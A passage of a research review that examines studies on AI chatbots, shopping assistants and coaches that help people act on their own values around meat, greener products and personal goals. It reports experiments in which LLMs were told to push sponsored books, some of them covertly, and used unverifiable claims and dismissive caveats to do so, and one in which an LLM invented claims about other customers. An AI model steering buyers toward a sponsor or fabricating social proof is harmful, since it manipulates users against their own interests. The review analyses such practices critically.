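A month after the messages ended, the control group had cut down by two servings a week without any persuasion. Recording their diet may have made them more aware of it, or they may have happened to eat differently that week. If Wolstenholme and colleagues had looked only at the students who received messages, they would have credited the chatbot with a fall of three servings or more, most of which also happened in the control group. The study by Karakaş and Jaeger can't rule out a similar change in beliefs without persuasion.

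Only the combined messages had a statistically significant effect at one month, but they may not work best, because the three message groups did not differ significantly from each other. Wolstenholme and colleagues also cite an Italian trial with the opposite pattern, in which health and environmental messages each worked but the combination did not. Chance is a good explanation for both patterns. The British trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly two servings a week, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

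The effects are still larger than one would expect from the meta-analysis of meat trials by Green and colleagues. Daily contact and a specific limit may have helped. Students who had agreed to eat no more than two portions also knew what answer was expected, which may have biased their reports. And the outcome covered only red and processed meat, so some students may have switched to chicken.

Neither trial tested a conversation, but both sent people daily reminders. An LLM could easily do the same, and could also respond if someone wrote back that the canteen only had sausages.

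### Simulated meat eaters

Testing messages on simulated people would be much cheaper than on real people. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues, 2025), one LLM tried to persuade another to eat less meat. The second LLM played either a young, educated, open-minded woman in a city, whom the researchers expected to be easy to persuade, or an older, conservative man with a low income in the countryside. In each of five rounds, the simulated person reflected on the conversation, then answered a psychological questionnaire, then replied. The researchers kept the questionnaire answers out of the later conversation to prevent them from influencing it.

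Across 400 conversations, the average answers were fairly close to published averages for real people. The older man's intention to eat less meat first fell and then rose after about three rounds. Ahnert and colleagues compare this pattern to the backlash that real people sometimes show.

LLMs imitating real people can match their average answers but still respond differently to persuasion. In the environmental chats that Doudkin and colleagues tested, the intentions of participants simulated by LLMs changed far more than those of the real participants.

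The simulated people were also too consistent. Their attitudes and intentions correlated at r = 0.96, so one accounts for about 92% of the variation in the other. Ahnert and colleagues note that such high correlations are uncommon in real data and may come from using two opposite characters. The value-action gap exists because people's attitudes, intentions and actions don't always match, so a simulation in which attitudes and intentions nearly always match leaves out what we want to study. The simulation also stops at intentions, so it doesn't test whether someone would act on them when cooking for a family that expects pork chops.

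Simulations are unreliable even for the easier task of choosing the most persuasive model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 LLMs. One test was adapted from the meat dialogues and scored each model by how much it raised the simulated person's intention to eat less meat. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25.

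Part of the disagreement came from models refusing to do some of the more manipulative tasks, which counted as a failure to persuade. Leaving out refusals would raise the agreement somewhat, but the test results would still differ. An animal charity therefore couldn't pick a chatbot from a general persuasion ranking and expect it to be the best at discussing meat, even with simulated people. Ahnert and colleagues suggest using simulations to find promising strategies and then testing those on humans, which seems reasonable as long as the human tests are done.

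### What remains weeks later

No published trial appears to have measured what people eat weeks after talking to an LLM about meat. Long follow-ups are rare in studies of digital tools for healthy and sustainable eating. In a review of 16 such studies, summarised by the medical news site ReachMD, only 31% had any follow-up and none followed people for more than three months.

The closest trial from 2026, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), concerned packaging. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary woman. Conversations lasted at least five minutes. Participants chose between more and less sustainable versions of four products on a screen, without buying anything.

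All four avatars immediately increased sustainable choices. Their advantage over the text chatbot was almost the same as over no conversation, which suggests that the text chatbot hardly changed these choices. This result is discouraging for typed conversations, but one product task is not enough to conclude that they don't work.

Only half of the participants, 287 people, returned about two months later. Those assigned to the whale avatar still made more sustainable choices than the control group, but the trial did not show that the whale worked better than the other avatars. The trial also included another session with the same avatar in between, so the result doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months.

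One vaccination trial did ask parents whether their children had been vaccinated. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports on 1,297 parents whose children were, or might have been, unvaccinated against human papillomavirus, which causes several cancers. Talking to a chatbot raised the parents' intention to vaccinate, and the effect was still present after 15 days but not after 45. Ordinary public health materials raised intention more at first and still had an effect at 45 days. Neither increased the number of vaccinations that parents reported. Some parents may not have been able to get an appointment within 45 days, but a study that ended with the conversation would have missed that intention rose without an increase in reported vaccinations.

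### A trial that could settle the question

None of the meat studies shows that AI helped people act on their own values. That would require all of the following: values recorded beforehand, observed behaviour, a randomised control group and a later check that people stand by what they did. The scripted trials come closest, because they had control groups and asked people about their eating. Carfora and colleagues also recorded people's intentions beforehand. Wolstenholme and colleagues asked students how environmentally friendly they considered themselves, but not whether they wanted to eat less meat.

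A better trial is feasible with methods that already exist:

1. Several weeks before anything else, researchers ask people about a range of everyday habits and values. The questions include how much farm animals matter to them and what, if anything, they think this means for how they should eat.
2. Everyone keeps a daily food diary for a week. As in *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, only people who complete at least five days go on to the next stage, which removes many likely dropouts before the groups exist.
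3. A computer assigns people at random to a conversation about food and their stated values or to an equally long one about sleep. The chatbot uses facts that the researchers have checked, helps people plan meals that fit what they wrote, and doesn't press those who are content with how they eat.
4. People keep the diary again in the following weeks and in week 9. *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, a trial without AI, used this schedule, with a notification at 7 pm and reminders one and two hours later.
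5. Finally, researchers explain the purpose of the trial, correct any errors the chatbot made, and ask people whether they are glad of any change.

The diary should cover all animal products, and also sleep and exercise, to make the study's purpose less obvious. Participants can still distort their answers, so the researchers should ask some of them to share canteen or supermarket records as a check.

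People can keep up this sort of recording. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, 81 of 87 participants finished, with a voucher each week and one worth twice as much at the end. A larger trial would probably have a higher dropout rate, so the calculation below assumes that 74% finish, as in the trial by Wolstenholme and colleagues.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people to recruit per group is about

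*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) / (*d*² × *f*),

where *r* is the correlation between a person's eating before and after, and *f* is the share who finish. The term with *r* appears because the first diary lets researchers subtract much of the variation between people who always eat a lot of meat and people who rarely do. The table assumes *r* = 0.6, which is a guess.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | Finishers needed per group, ignoring the first diary | Finishers needed, using the first diary | People to recruit per group |
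|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 11,200 | 15,100 |
| 0.07 | 3,200 | 2,050 | 2,770 |
| 0.12 | 1,090 | 700 | 940 |

The two smaller effects, 0.07 and 0.12, span the range expected from earlier attempts to reduce meat consumption. Weekly servings of red and processed meat had a standard deviation of about 3.5 among the British students, so an effect of 0.07 would mean about one fewer serving a month. An effect of 0.12 is the earlier estimate for people who want to eat less meat, assuming they make up 60% of the population.

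Researchers could recruit only people who want to eat less meat and would need 940 per group. But then they couldn't tell whether the chatbot also pushes people who don't want to change. If they recruited people without that restriction, 1,570 per group would include about 940 who want to eat less. About 465 of the others in each group would finish the study, enough to estimate the effect on them to within about 0.10 standard deviations.

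The trial would need 3,140 people in total. Paying them £30 each, twice what Wolstenholme and colleagues paid students, would cost about £94,000. If the effect on people who want to change is only 0.07, the trial would need about 4,600 people per group, nearly three times as many.

The vaccination trial is a good reason to add a group that reads a leaflet with the same facts and meal suggestions. If the chatbot's advantage over the leaflet is half its advantage over the chat about sleep, detecting the smaller difference would take four times as many people in each group.

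## Shopping with an AI assistant: the buyer's values and the seller's aims

The chatbots in the meat studies talked to people, who then shopped and ate on their own. A shopping assistant is still there when people choose, so it is better placed both to help them act on a stated value and to sell to them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that by early 2026, Google was showing ads in its AI search summaries and OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT. They also cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

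### Where an assistant can steer a purchase

Suppose a shopper tells an assistant that they want eggs from hens that go outdoors and would pay up to £1 extra for them. The assistant can influence the shopper's choice at four points.

| Point of influence | Serving the buyer's stated value | Serving a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Asks what "outdoors" means to the buyer and whether the £1 limit is firm | Asks only about things the sponsored eggs do well on, such as size and price |
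| Products listed | Includes every box that meets the standard and the price limit | Leaves out a better box, or adds a sponsored one that fails the standard |
| Order | Puts the closest match first | Puts the sponsored box first |
| Descriptions | Gives the same facts about every box, including drawbacks | Praises the sponsored box and adds caveats to the others |

The shopper sees the order and the descriptions but can't easily spot a missing box or a question that never came up. The list probably matters a good deal. *Straight to the Product* (2026) provides evidence from several websites that an assistant's answer shapes which products people go on to view. It also notes that most evaluations of shopping assistants assess only the answer, not what the shopper does after the conversation. There is now a large experiment on order and descriptions.

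### A bookshop with random sponsors

Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40. A computer randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to one of five leading LLMs, which searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In one chatbot version, the sponsored book came first but kept its neutral description. In the other three, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these versions included a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in another the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

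Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
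|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Promotion on the search page hardly worked. Shoppers there did not pick sponsored books significantly more often than the 20% expected from random choice. The persuading chatbot nearly tripled the search page's rate, reaching about 41 percentage points above random choice. Moving from search to chat made little difference when the descriptions stayed neutral. The results were similar for all five LLMs.

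The label and warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The comparison is also imperfect because the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, in a second study with new participants. But even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the effect in place. The low detection score in the labelled version is ambiguous too, because people who saw the label and thought the recommendation fair could reasonably have reported no bias.

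Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, halving its advantage over blind choice. When the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, 14.6% of people noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when it didn't. Most of those who noticed could say which books the chatbot had pushed.

### How the chatbots sold

Salvi and colleagues had three LLMs label the tactics in each book description and checked a sample against human judgements. When the chatbots persuaded openly, they used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books but not for the others. They claimed that a book suited the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often when it was sponsored. They also made plausible claims that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, for example about a book's critical reception, 43 points more often for sponsored books. Outright false claims were rare.

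Adding caveats about the alternatives and describing them in flat, minimal terms were the tactics most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book. Fitting the book to the reader came third. The chatbots chose their own tactics in response to each conversation, so these links may not be causal. If they are, checking an assistant's claims about the sponsored product would miss much of the problem. An assistant could steer a shopper without saying anything false, by describing the sponsored eggs accurately and mentioning that the free-range box has a few poor reviews.

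Buyers may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by asking the assistant for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four earlier experiments on such recommendations with twelve LLMs. A request of perhaps 20 words from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A table may help because each product gets the same columns, which leaves the model less room to praise one and neglect the rest. The experiments tested only what models recommend, without real shoppers, and a buyer has to suspect a problem before asking for a table.

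### Keeping the book is weak evidence of fit

Between 30.3% and 38.7% of people in each condition kept their book when first offered the dollar, and no two conditions differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. They may well be right, but conviction is little evidence of whether the book suited the reader better than the alternatives.

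The computer picked the sponsored book at random. If it had picked another of the same five, many of the same people would presumably have chosen that one and kept it about as often. Keeping the book therefore shows that it was worth more than a dollar to them, but not that it was the one their own priorities favoured.

The comparison could also have missed a real loss, because it was between conditions and not between sponsored and unsponsored books. Suppose people keep 35% of the books they choose freely but only half that share of the books a chatbot steered them to. Persuasion moved about 39 more people in every 100 to sponsored books than the search page did, so the overall share keeping their book would fall by about 7 points, which is roughly the margin of error for two groups of 400 people.

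After the reveal, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, meaning that roughly one in seven of those who had chosen to keep it changed their minds. Some may have decided that the book wasn't what they wanted, and others may just have resented the manipulation.

This weakens the follow-up check proposed at the start of the report, in which researchers ask people whether they stand by what they did. Regret is still a warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that a purchase fitted someone's values. A better check would be to offer people a swap. If someone bought eggs after talking to an assistant, researchers could show them the box that best matches what they wrote weeks earlier, with its price, and let them exchange theirs for it without extra effort.

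### The same persuasion with different sponsors

Whether a persuading assistant helps or harms a buyer's values depends on what it promotes. Imagine that a share *m* of buyers take whatever the chatbot promotes and that everyone else chooses as they would have anyway, picking a sponsored product one time in five. The share choosing a sponsored product is then

*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*).

Setting this equal to the 61.2% in the bookshop gives *m* = 0.515, as if about half of the readers had let the chatbot choose for them.

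We can apply this to shoppers who want eggs from hens that go outdoors. The other figures in this example are invented. Without any promotion, 60% of these shoppers would buy such eggs, and one in five boxes on the shelf qualifies.

| What the assistant promotes | Shoppers who buy eggs that fit their value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Only boxes that fit | 81% |
| Boxes picked at random | 39% |
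| Only boxes that don't fit | 29% |

Real shoppers would probably be harder to persuade than the readers in this experiment, because the five books in each list all matched the reader's request, the book was free, and few people have moral objections to a novel. Someone who objects to cages has a reason to resist, but nobody has tested how much that helps. Salvi and colleagues also had no group whose chatbot tried to find the book that suited the reader best, so their experiment measures only what an assistant can do for a seller.

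### Steering shoppers toward greener products

In the closest trial on the buyer's side, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people what they wanted from an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna, such as a dark roast or a pool. Each person then saw four products that met their most important wishes equally well. Two of the four were greener, meaning the coffees had packaging with an environmental claim and the hotels had an environmental certificate. An LLM wrote two sentences about each product, and participants picked the one they would consider buying.

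When the sentences covered only the person's wishes, 51% picked a greener product. Stating the green feature plainly, with a badge, hardly changed the share (54%). Describing the feature's benefits, such as less landfill waste, raised it to 69%, and saying that other customers had chosen the product for that feature raised it to 67%.

The 18-point increase from changing one of the two sentences and adding a badge is large compared with most results from studies on meat. However, nobody bought anything, and the researchers hid prices, brands and ratings so they wouldn't influence the choice. Price is one of the main reasons people don't buy what they say they value. The explanations only had to break a tie between equally suitable products, much as the question on the zoo's banner did between two burgers at the same price.

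The wording about other customers also had no data behind it. The instructions gave the LLM only the shopper's wishes and the product's features, so it had to invent the claim that people "have also widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging". The researchers' accuracy check found that 99.2% of the explanations were right about the green feature, but it did not cover claims about other customers. A shop that copied this method would be misleading people, though for a good cause, with no obvious gain, since describing the benefits worked at least as well.

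It is also unclear whether the extra green choices were value-consistent changes. Halimeh and colleagues didn't ask participants how much they valued nature until after they had chosen. The effect remained after adjusting for the answers, which they take as a sign that the explanations don't only influence people already inclined to choose green products. That is good news for a public campaign, but a concern for value-consistent change, because the explanations may also have moved people who didn't share the value. If 60% of shoppers wanted the greener product, the other 40% did not, and the explanations moved both groups equally, the 18-point rise would make choices only 3.6 points more consistent with people's values. Shoppers who don't care either way would lose little, as long as the greener product is as good and costs the same.

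Participants were about equally satisfied with their choice whichever sentences they read, so satisfaction did not distinguish the conditions any better than whether they kept the book.

Evidence on healthier products is even thinner. Halimeh and colleagues cite an experiment by El Majjodi and colleagues in which explanations written by an LLM nudged people toward healthier recipes about as well as traffic-light labels did, but participants were choosing recipes, not buying food. In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's trial of talking avatars, people chose between a greener product and another at the same price. The avatars increased the number of greener products people chose by about half a product out of four, but none of them made people more willing to donate to a climate cause.

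An assistant could also help by finding out what the buyer doesn't know. Van der Sluis and Azzopardi (2025), in *Search Changes Consumers' Minds*, recruited 308 people who were buying something worth about $100 or more, mostly electronics. The researchers randomly assigned each person one ethical aspect of the product, such as labour conditions, to look into for about ten minutes with an ordinary search engine. The average importance participants gave their assigned aspect rose from 2.57 to 2.90.

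How much people searched was unrelated to the change in their ratings. Ratings rose more among people who realised they had been missing something relevant to their decision, and among those who found the information easy to find and understand. One participant admitted assuming, without checking, that ethically sourced goods were overpriced and badly made, an assumption an AI assistant could check in seconds.

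The study had no control group, and people who have just researched labour conditions at a researcher's request may feel they ought to rate those conditions as more important. The researchers also didn't record what anyone bought. Because they assigned topics at random, many participants looked into something they had never said they cared about.

### A meat counter arranged around values

Changing the shop itself may do more than changing the words. Peeters, van der Werff and Tromp (2022), in *Designing for value-behaviour consistency*, designed a service called Tomorrow's Menu, which has people choose their meat at home instead of in a busy shop. It involves no AI, but an assistant could easily run something like it:

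1. At home, people answer questions about their values and see which of three types of farm fits them best.
2. If they want to, they become members of that type of farm and pay toward its meat in advance.
3. In the shop, labels point out the matching meat, and a discount brings its price down to that of the cheapest meat.

The researchers tested the service in a simulated shop, where participants had up to €12.50 to spend on meat, wine and chocolates. Of those who had seen Tomorrow's Menu, 1% chose the unsustainable meat, compared with 18% of the control group. Judging from the published statistics, these were 1 person out of 76 and 9 out of 50.

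The service was meant to make people's choices depend more on how much they valued nature, but the trial found no significant effect of this kind. It had little chance of finding one, because nearly everyone valued nature highly and only ten people in the whole study chose the unsustainable meat. The control group's choices in this simulation also look unlike real shopping, since 82% chose one of the more sustainable meats without any help.

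Even the fall from 18% to 1% is hard to interpret. The discount removed the price difference at the shelf, so the result doesn't show that thinking about values had any effect. The researchers also assigned people to groups alphabetically rather than at random. The Tomorrow's Menu group made up about two thirds of the participants at the start but only 60% of those who finished, so its members dropped out at a higher rate, perhaps because the service didn't appeal to them.

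Paying in advance may be the most promising part. Someone who has already paid for better meat no longer has to choose between their values and their budget while tired and in a hurry. Prepayment is more than a nudge because it changes the price at the shelf, but the buyer agrees to it beforehand and can see what it costs.

### When the assistant does the buying

Some assistants can complete a purchase themselves, which could narrow the value-action gap without any persuasion. An assistant doesn't get tired or shop out of habit, and it could apply a preference the buyer states once to every later order. This would work only if it followed that preference even when a cheaper or better-reviewed product was available, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether assistants do this.

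In the nearest test, users don't state the preference being tested, which is to avoid harming animals. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, gave ten LLMs requests for trips and let them book an activity. In one case, the user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a cathedral tour. An agent choosing at random would avoid harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two avoided it 19% of the time.

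Those results show that buyers who care about animals can't rely on an agent to guess that they do. They don't show that the agents ignored anyone's values. The researchers wrote the harmful activities to match the requests most closely, so an agent that looked only for the best match would book them. Some users who ask for a spectacle in Seville might be happy with a bullfight.

In a second version, the agents' instructions described the travel company as one that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places, without ruling out any activity. The share of bookings that avoided harm rose in every model, by 17 to 77 percentage points and by 48 on average. Brazilek and colleagues note that some of this increase may come from a general tendency to follow instructions. That would be encouraging for buyers, because an agent that responds to a company's stated values might also respond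 to the buyer's. But the company writes the agent's basic instructions, and it could just as easily state values that favour harmful activities such as bullfights.

Agents may also lack the skill to meet several requirements at once, such as "free-range, under £4, from a nearby farm, delivered by Friday". *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on difficult shopping requests with many requirements, and GPT-5.2 scored only 17.76%. Newer models have since replaced it and probably do better. A buyer would still want to know which requirement the agent drops when it can't meet them all, since a missing welfare standard is harder to notice than a late delivery.

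Testing this would cost little because it needs no human participants. Researchers could give agents a shopping list and a saved preference for free-range eggs, then vary how much more those eggs cost and how long ago the buyer stated the preference. In some runs, the company would instruct the agent to favour a sponsored box of eggs from caged hens. Researchers would measure the share of orders that followed the preference, and how often the agent told the buyer when an order didn't.

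No published trial appears to have recorded what shoppers value, given some of them an AI assistant that serves those values, and then measured what they bought with their own money. A trial with people would cost more than the bookshop experiment but could reuse most of its design. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20% in the share who buy the product they had said they wanted.

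## Advice and coaching toward goals people set themselves

Someone who tells a chatbot "I want to eat less meat" has said what change they want, which most of the meat and shopping trials did not establish. An AI coach can then help them reach that goal without trying to change it. The coaching still has to change what they do, though, and the goal may stop feeling like their own if the chatbot writes it for them.

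### From a goal to a plan

A coaching conversation usually has five parts. Suppose an office worker wants to eat less meat because of how farm animals live.

1. Naming the goal: the coach asks what they want and why, and they settle on three weekday lunches without meat.
2. Finding the obstacle: they explain that they arrive at the canteen hungry and see the sausages first.
3. Making an if-then plan: they write, "If I walk into the canteen, then I'll go straight to the vegetarian counter."
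4. Reminding: the coach sends them that sentence just before lunch.
5. Reviewing: on Friday, the coach asks how the week went. If the vegetarian counter sold out twice, they might plan to bring a sandwich.

Psychologists call if-then plans implementation intentions. Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that a goal specifies only the result someone wants, while an if-then plan links a particular situation to a particular action. The situation then prompts the action, so the person has less to decide on the spot. This could help people change what they eat, because familiar surroundings otherwise tend to trigger the usual choice.

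Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies in which such plans had an average effect of d = 0.65. A newer meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 across outcomes that included thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. Effects of that size would move the average person to between the 61st and 75th percentile. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, and when people rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

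Even the low end of that range is about four times the average effect in the meat trials. This comparison favors planning, because the meat trials excluded immediate effects and many of their participants had never asked to change. The pledge, plan and reminder that Mathur and colleagues added to their documentary had no clear effect. Planning prompts also did not stand out in the petition experiments, where people could sign within minutes.

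Evidence also supports the review at the end of the week. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 138 experiments in which getting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals (d = 0.40). The effect was stronger when people also reported their progress publicly or made a commitment to others.

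### Who writes the goal

An LLM can quickly write well-formed goals, but people may be less likely to act on them than on goals they write themselves. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. A random half then wrote three goals of their own. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

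| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the wording (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Feeling that the goals reflect what one truly wants (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Reported acting on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who came back after two weeks. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 16 to 36. People also remembered their own goals more accurately, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

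Chi and colleagues conclude that people were less motivated by the AI-written goals because those goals did not feel like their own. A simpler explanation is that the AI often chose goals people didn't want. The questions about the past year deliberately did not ask about goals, so GPT-5.2 had to guess people's goals from what had happened to them. People who wrote their own goals could choose something they already meant to do or had started. A fairer test of authorship would have everyone name their goals first and then have the AI reword half of them.

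On either explanation, a coach should ask people for their goals before suggesting any. This seems to matter most for people with little confidence in their own abilities, whose loss of ownership was about 55% larger than that of confident people. Chi and colleagues also expect these less confident people to ask AI for help most often.

A chatbot can also help people improve goals they write themselves. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a 543-person experiment on chatbots that offer guidance, suggestions and feedback. According to Chi and colleagues, this help led to better goals and if-then plans, but didn't make people more committed to their goals or strengthen their intention to act.

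### Advice that people say they followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested what people do after asking an LLM about their own lives. The study took place in July 2025 with 2,302 people, broadly representative of British adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions to help them settle on a problem. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their problems, and the ninth discussed hobbies.

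The eight advice groups covered every combination of three choices: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it had instructions to give concrete advice, and whether it had access to the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because the chatbot also made suggestions to them, about four in every ten exchanges. Someone who tried a board game it recommended could count as having followed its advice.

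The 16-point difference is therefore between two kinds of advice, and doesn't measure how much more people did than they would have done without any. Someone who would have taken up walking anyway can truthfully say that they followed advice to walk more. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that some may have misremembered it or given the answer that made them look good.

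Researchers could deal with the first problem by asking each person for three goals, having the chatbot coach them on one chosen at random, and later checking all three. A trial of about 400 people would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who act on a goal. Coaching on one goal might take time away from the other two, which would exaggerate the effect, so the trial should also include a group that gets no coaching.

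When the AI had access to personal data, 77.7% of people said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The 95% interval for this difference is from almost zero to 8 percentage points. Personalisation also helped only a little in the political experiments, but here the data included people's own answers about the problem, which may have made the advice more practical. Neither the safety instructions nor the instructions to be concrete had a clear effect.

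People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. The advice was mostly safe. A filter checked every message before participants saw it, and the researchers later judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one of these.

The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being, but by the follow-up the two groups were about equal. People advised by a model with access to their personal data had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those advised without it, but not higher than the hobby group. People who followed advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't, but this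 was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the chatbot improved well-being. Well-being is also a different outcome from reaching a goal. Someone who applies for a new job may have done what they wanted and be no happier three weeks later.

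### AI coaches compared with simpler help

Schimpf and colleagues measured progress toward goals directly. They asked 517 employed adults to set three goals each for the coming month and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group only typed in their goals. The second group first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their work and priorities. The third group talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, a career coach that used the LLM Claude Sonnet.

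Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.02 without help, 3.34 with the questions and 3.45 with Leon. Leon's users reported more progress than the group without help (d = 0.33, p = .016), but not clearly more than the group with the questions. A rough 95% confidence interval for that 0.11-point difference runs from 0.25 points in favour of the questions to 0.48 in favour of Leon. The comparison may also be biased towards the questions, because 53 people in that group gave up during the first session and those who remained were probably more persistent.

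Leon's users felt more accountable for their progress than people who answered written questions (d = 0.43), and people who felt more accountable reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues see this as the clearest advantage of a conversation. But people who feel accountable may also exaggerate what they have done.

About 40% of the goals Leon's users chose were unrelated to their careers, compared with 13% in the group without help and 11% in the group with written questions. Leon had instructions to follow people's own priorities, so it may have helped them notice what mattered more to them. But the researchers didn't record anyone's goals before the conversation, so we can't tell whether Leon uncovered those goals or suggested them.

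An exercise trial used Apple Watch data instead of self-reports. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 54 Americans one of two versions of an app for four weeks. In one version, an LLM coach called Beebo asked about people's goals and obstacles, helped them plan each week, sent personal reminders and checked in on their progress. The other version asked the same questions on a form and had a menu for planning and standard reminders. Both versions showed a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their plans.

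Across both groups, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before. The increase was 692 steps smaller with Beebo, but the rough 95% confidence interval ran from 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more. Beebo's users improved more on another measure, the share getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week, which rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it. In groups this small, that difference is three or four people. Jörke and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect modest differences between the versions. It also had no group without an app, so some of the overall increase could be due to the season or to taking part in a paid study.

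Beebo had a clearer effect on how people thought about exercise. Stanford University (2026) reports that users became more satisfied with their activity and that some realised gardening counts as exercise. Feeling capable may well keep people exercising for longer than four weeks. But people can relieve cognitive dissonance by deciding that what they already do is enough. If a coach warmly praised someone for one vegetarian lunch, they might feel they had done their part and eat meat for the rest of the week.

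The seven-week nutrition trial in *When LLMs Can't Help* also found no consistent benefit from adding an LLM. Everyone had a simple chatbot that compared their food diary with targets from a calorie-counting app. For some, an LLM reworded the chatbot's messages, and for others it also offered counselling. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

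This trial is weak evidence about current AI coaches. It took place in 2024, used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and had fewer than 30 people in each group. The counselling did not use people's food diaries, and the researchers ruled out meal recommendations for safety reasons, although participants wanted them. A coach for the office worker would need to use food diaries and recommend meals.

There is even less evidence on smoking. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) gave 23 smokers a chatbot to see whether they would use it and find it acceptable. The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped anyone quit.

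A longer trial suggests that software can replace some human coaching. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, describes a 2025 trial in which 368 people received either an AI app with personalised daily notifications or a programme led by human coaches. After a year, 12.6% of the app group and 12.4% of the coached group had both lost at least 4% of their weight and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week. More people completed the app programme (64% compared with 50%). The app used notifications rather than conversation, so the result is weak evidence about LLM coaches, but it shows the value of help that people find easy to keep using.

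For the office worker, a form, a good if-then plan and a daily reminder might therefore provide most of the benefit. An LLM would help most when the plan fails and the worker needs a new one.

### Designs for reflection and decisions

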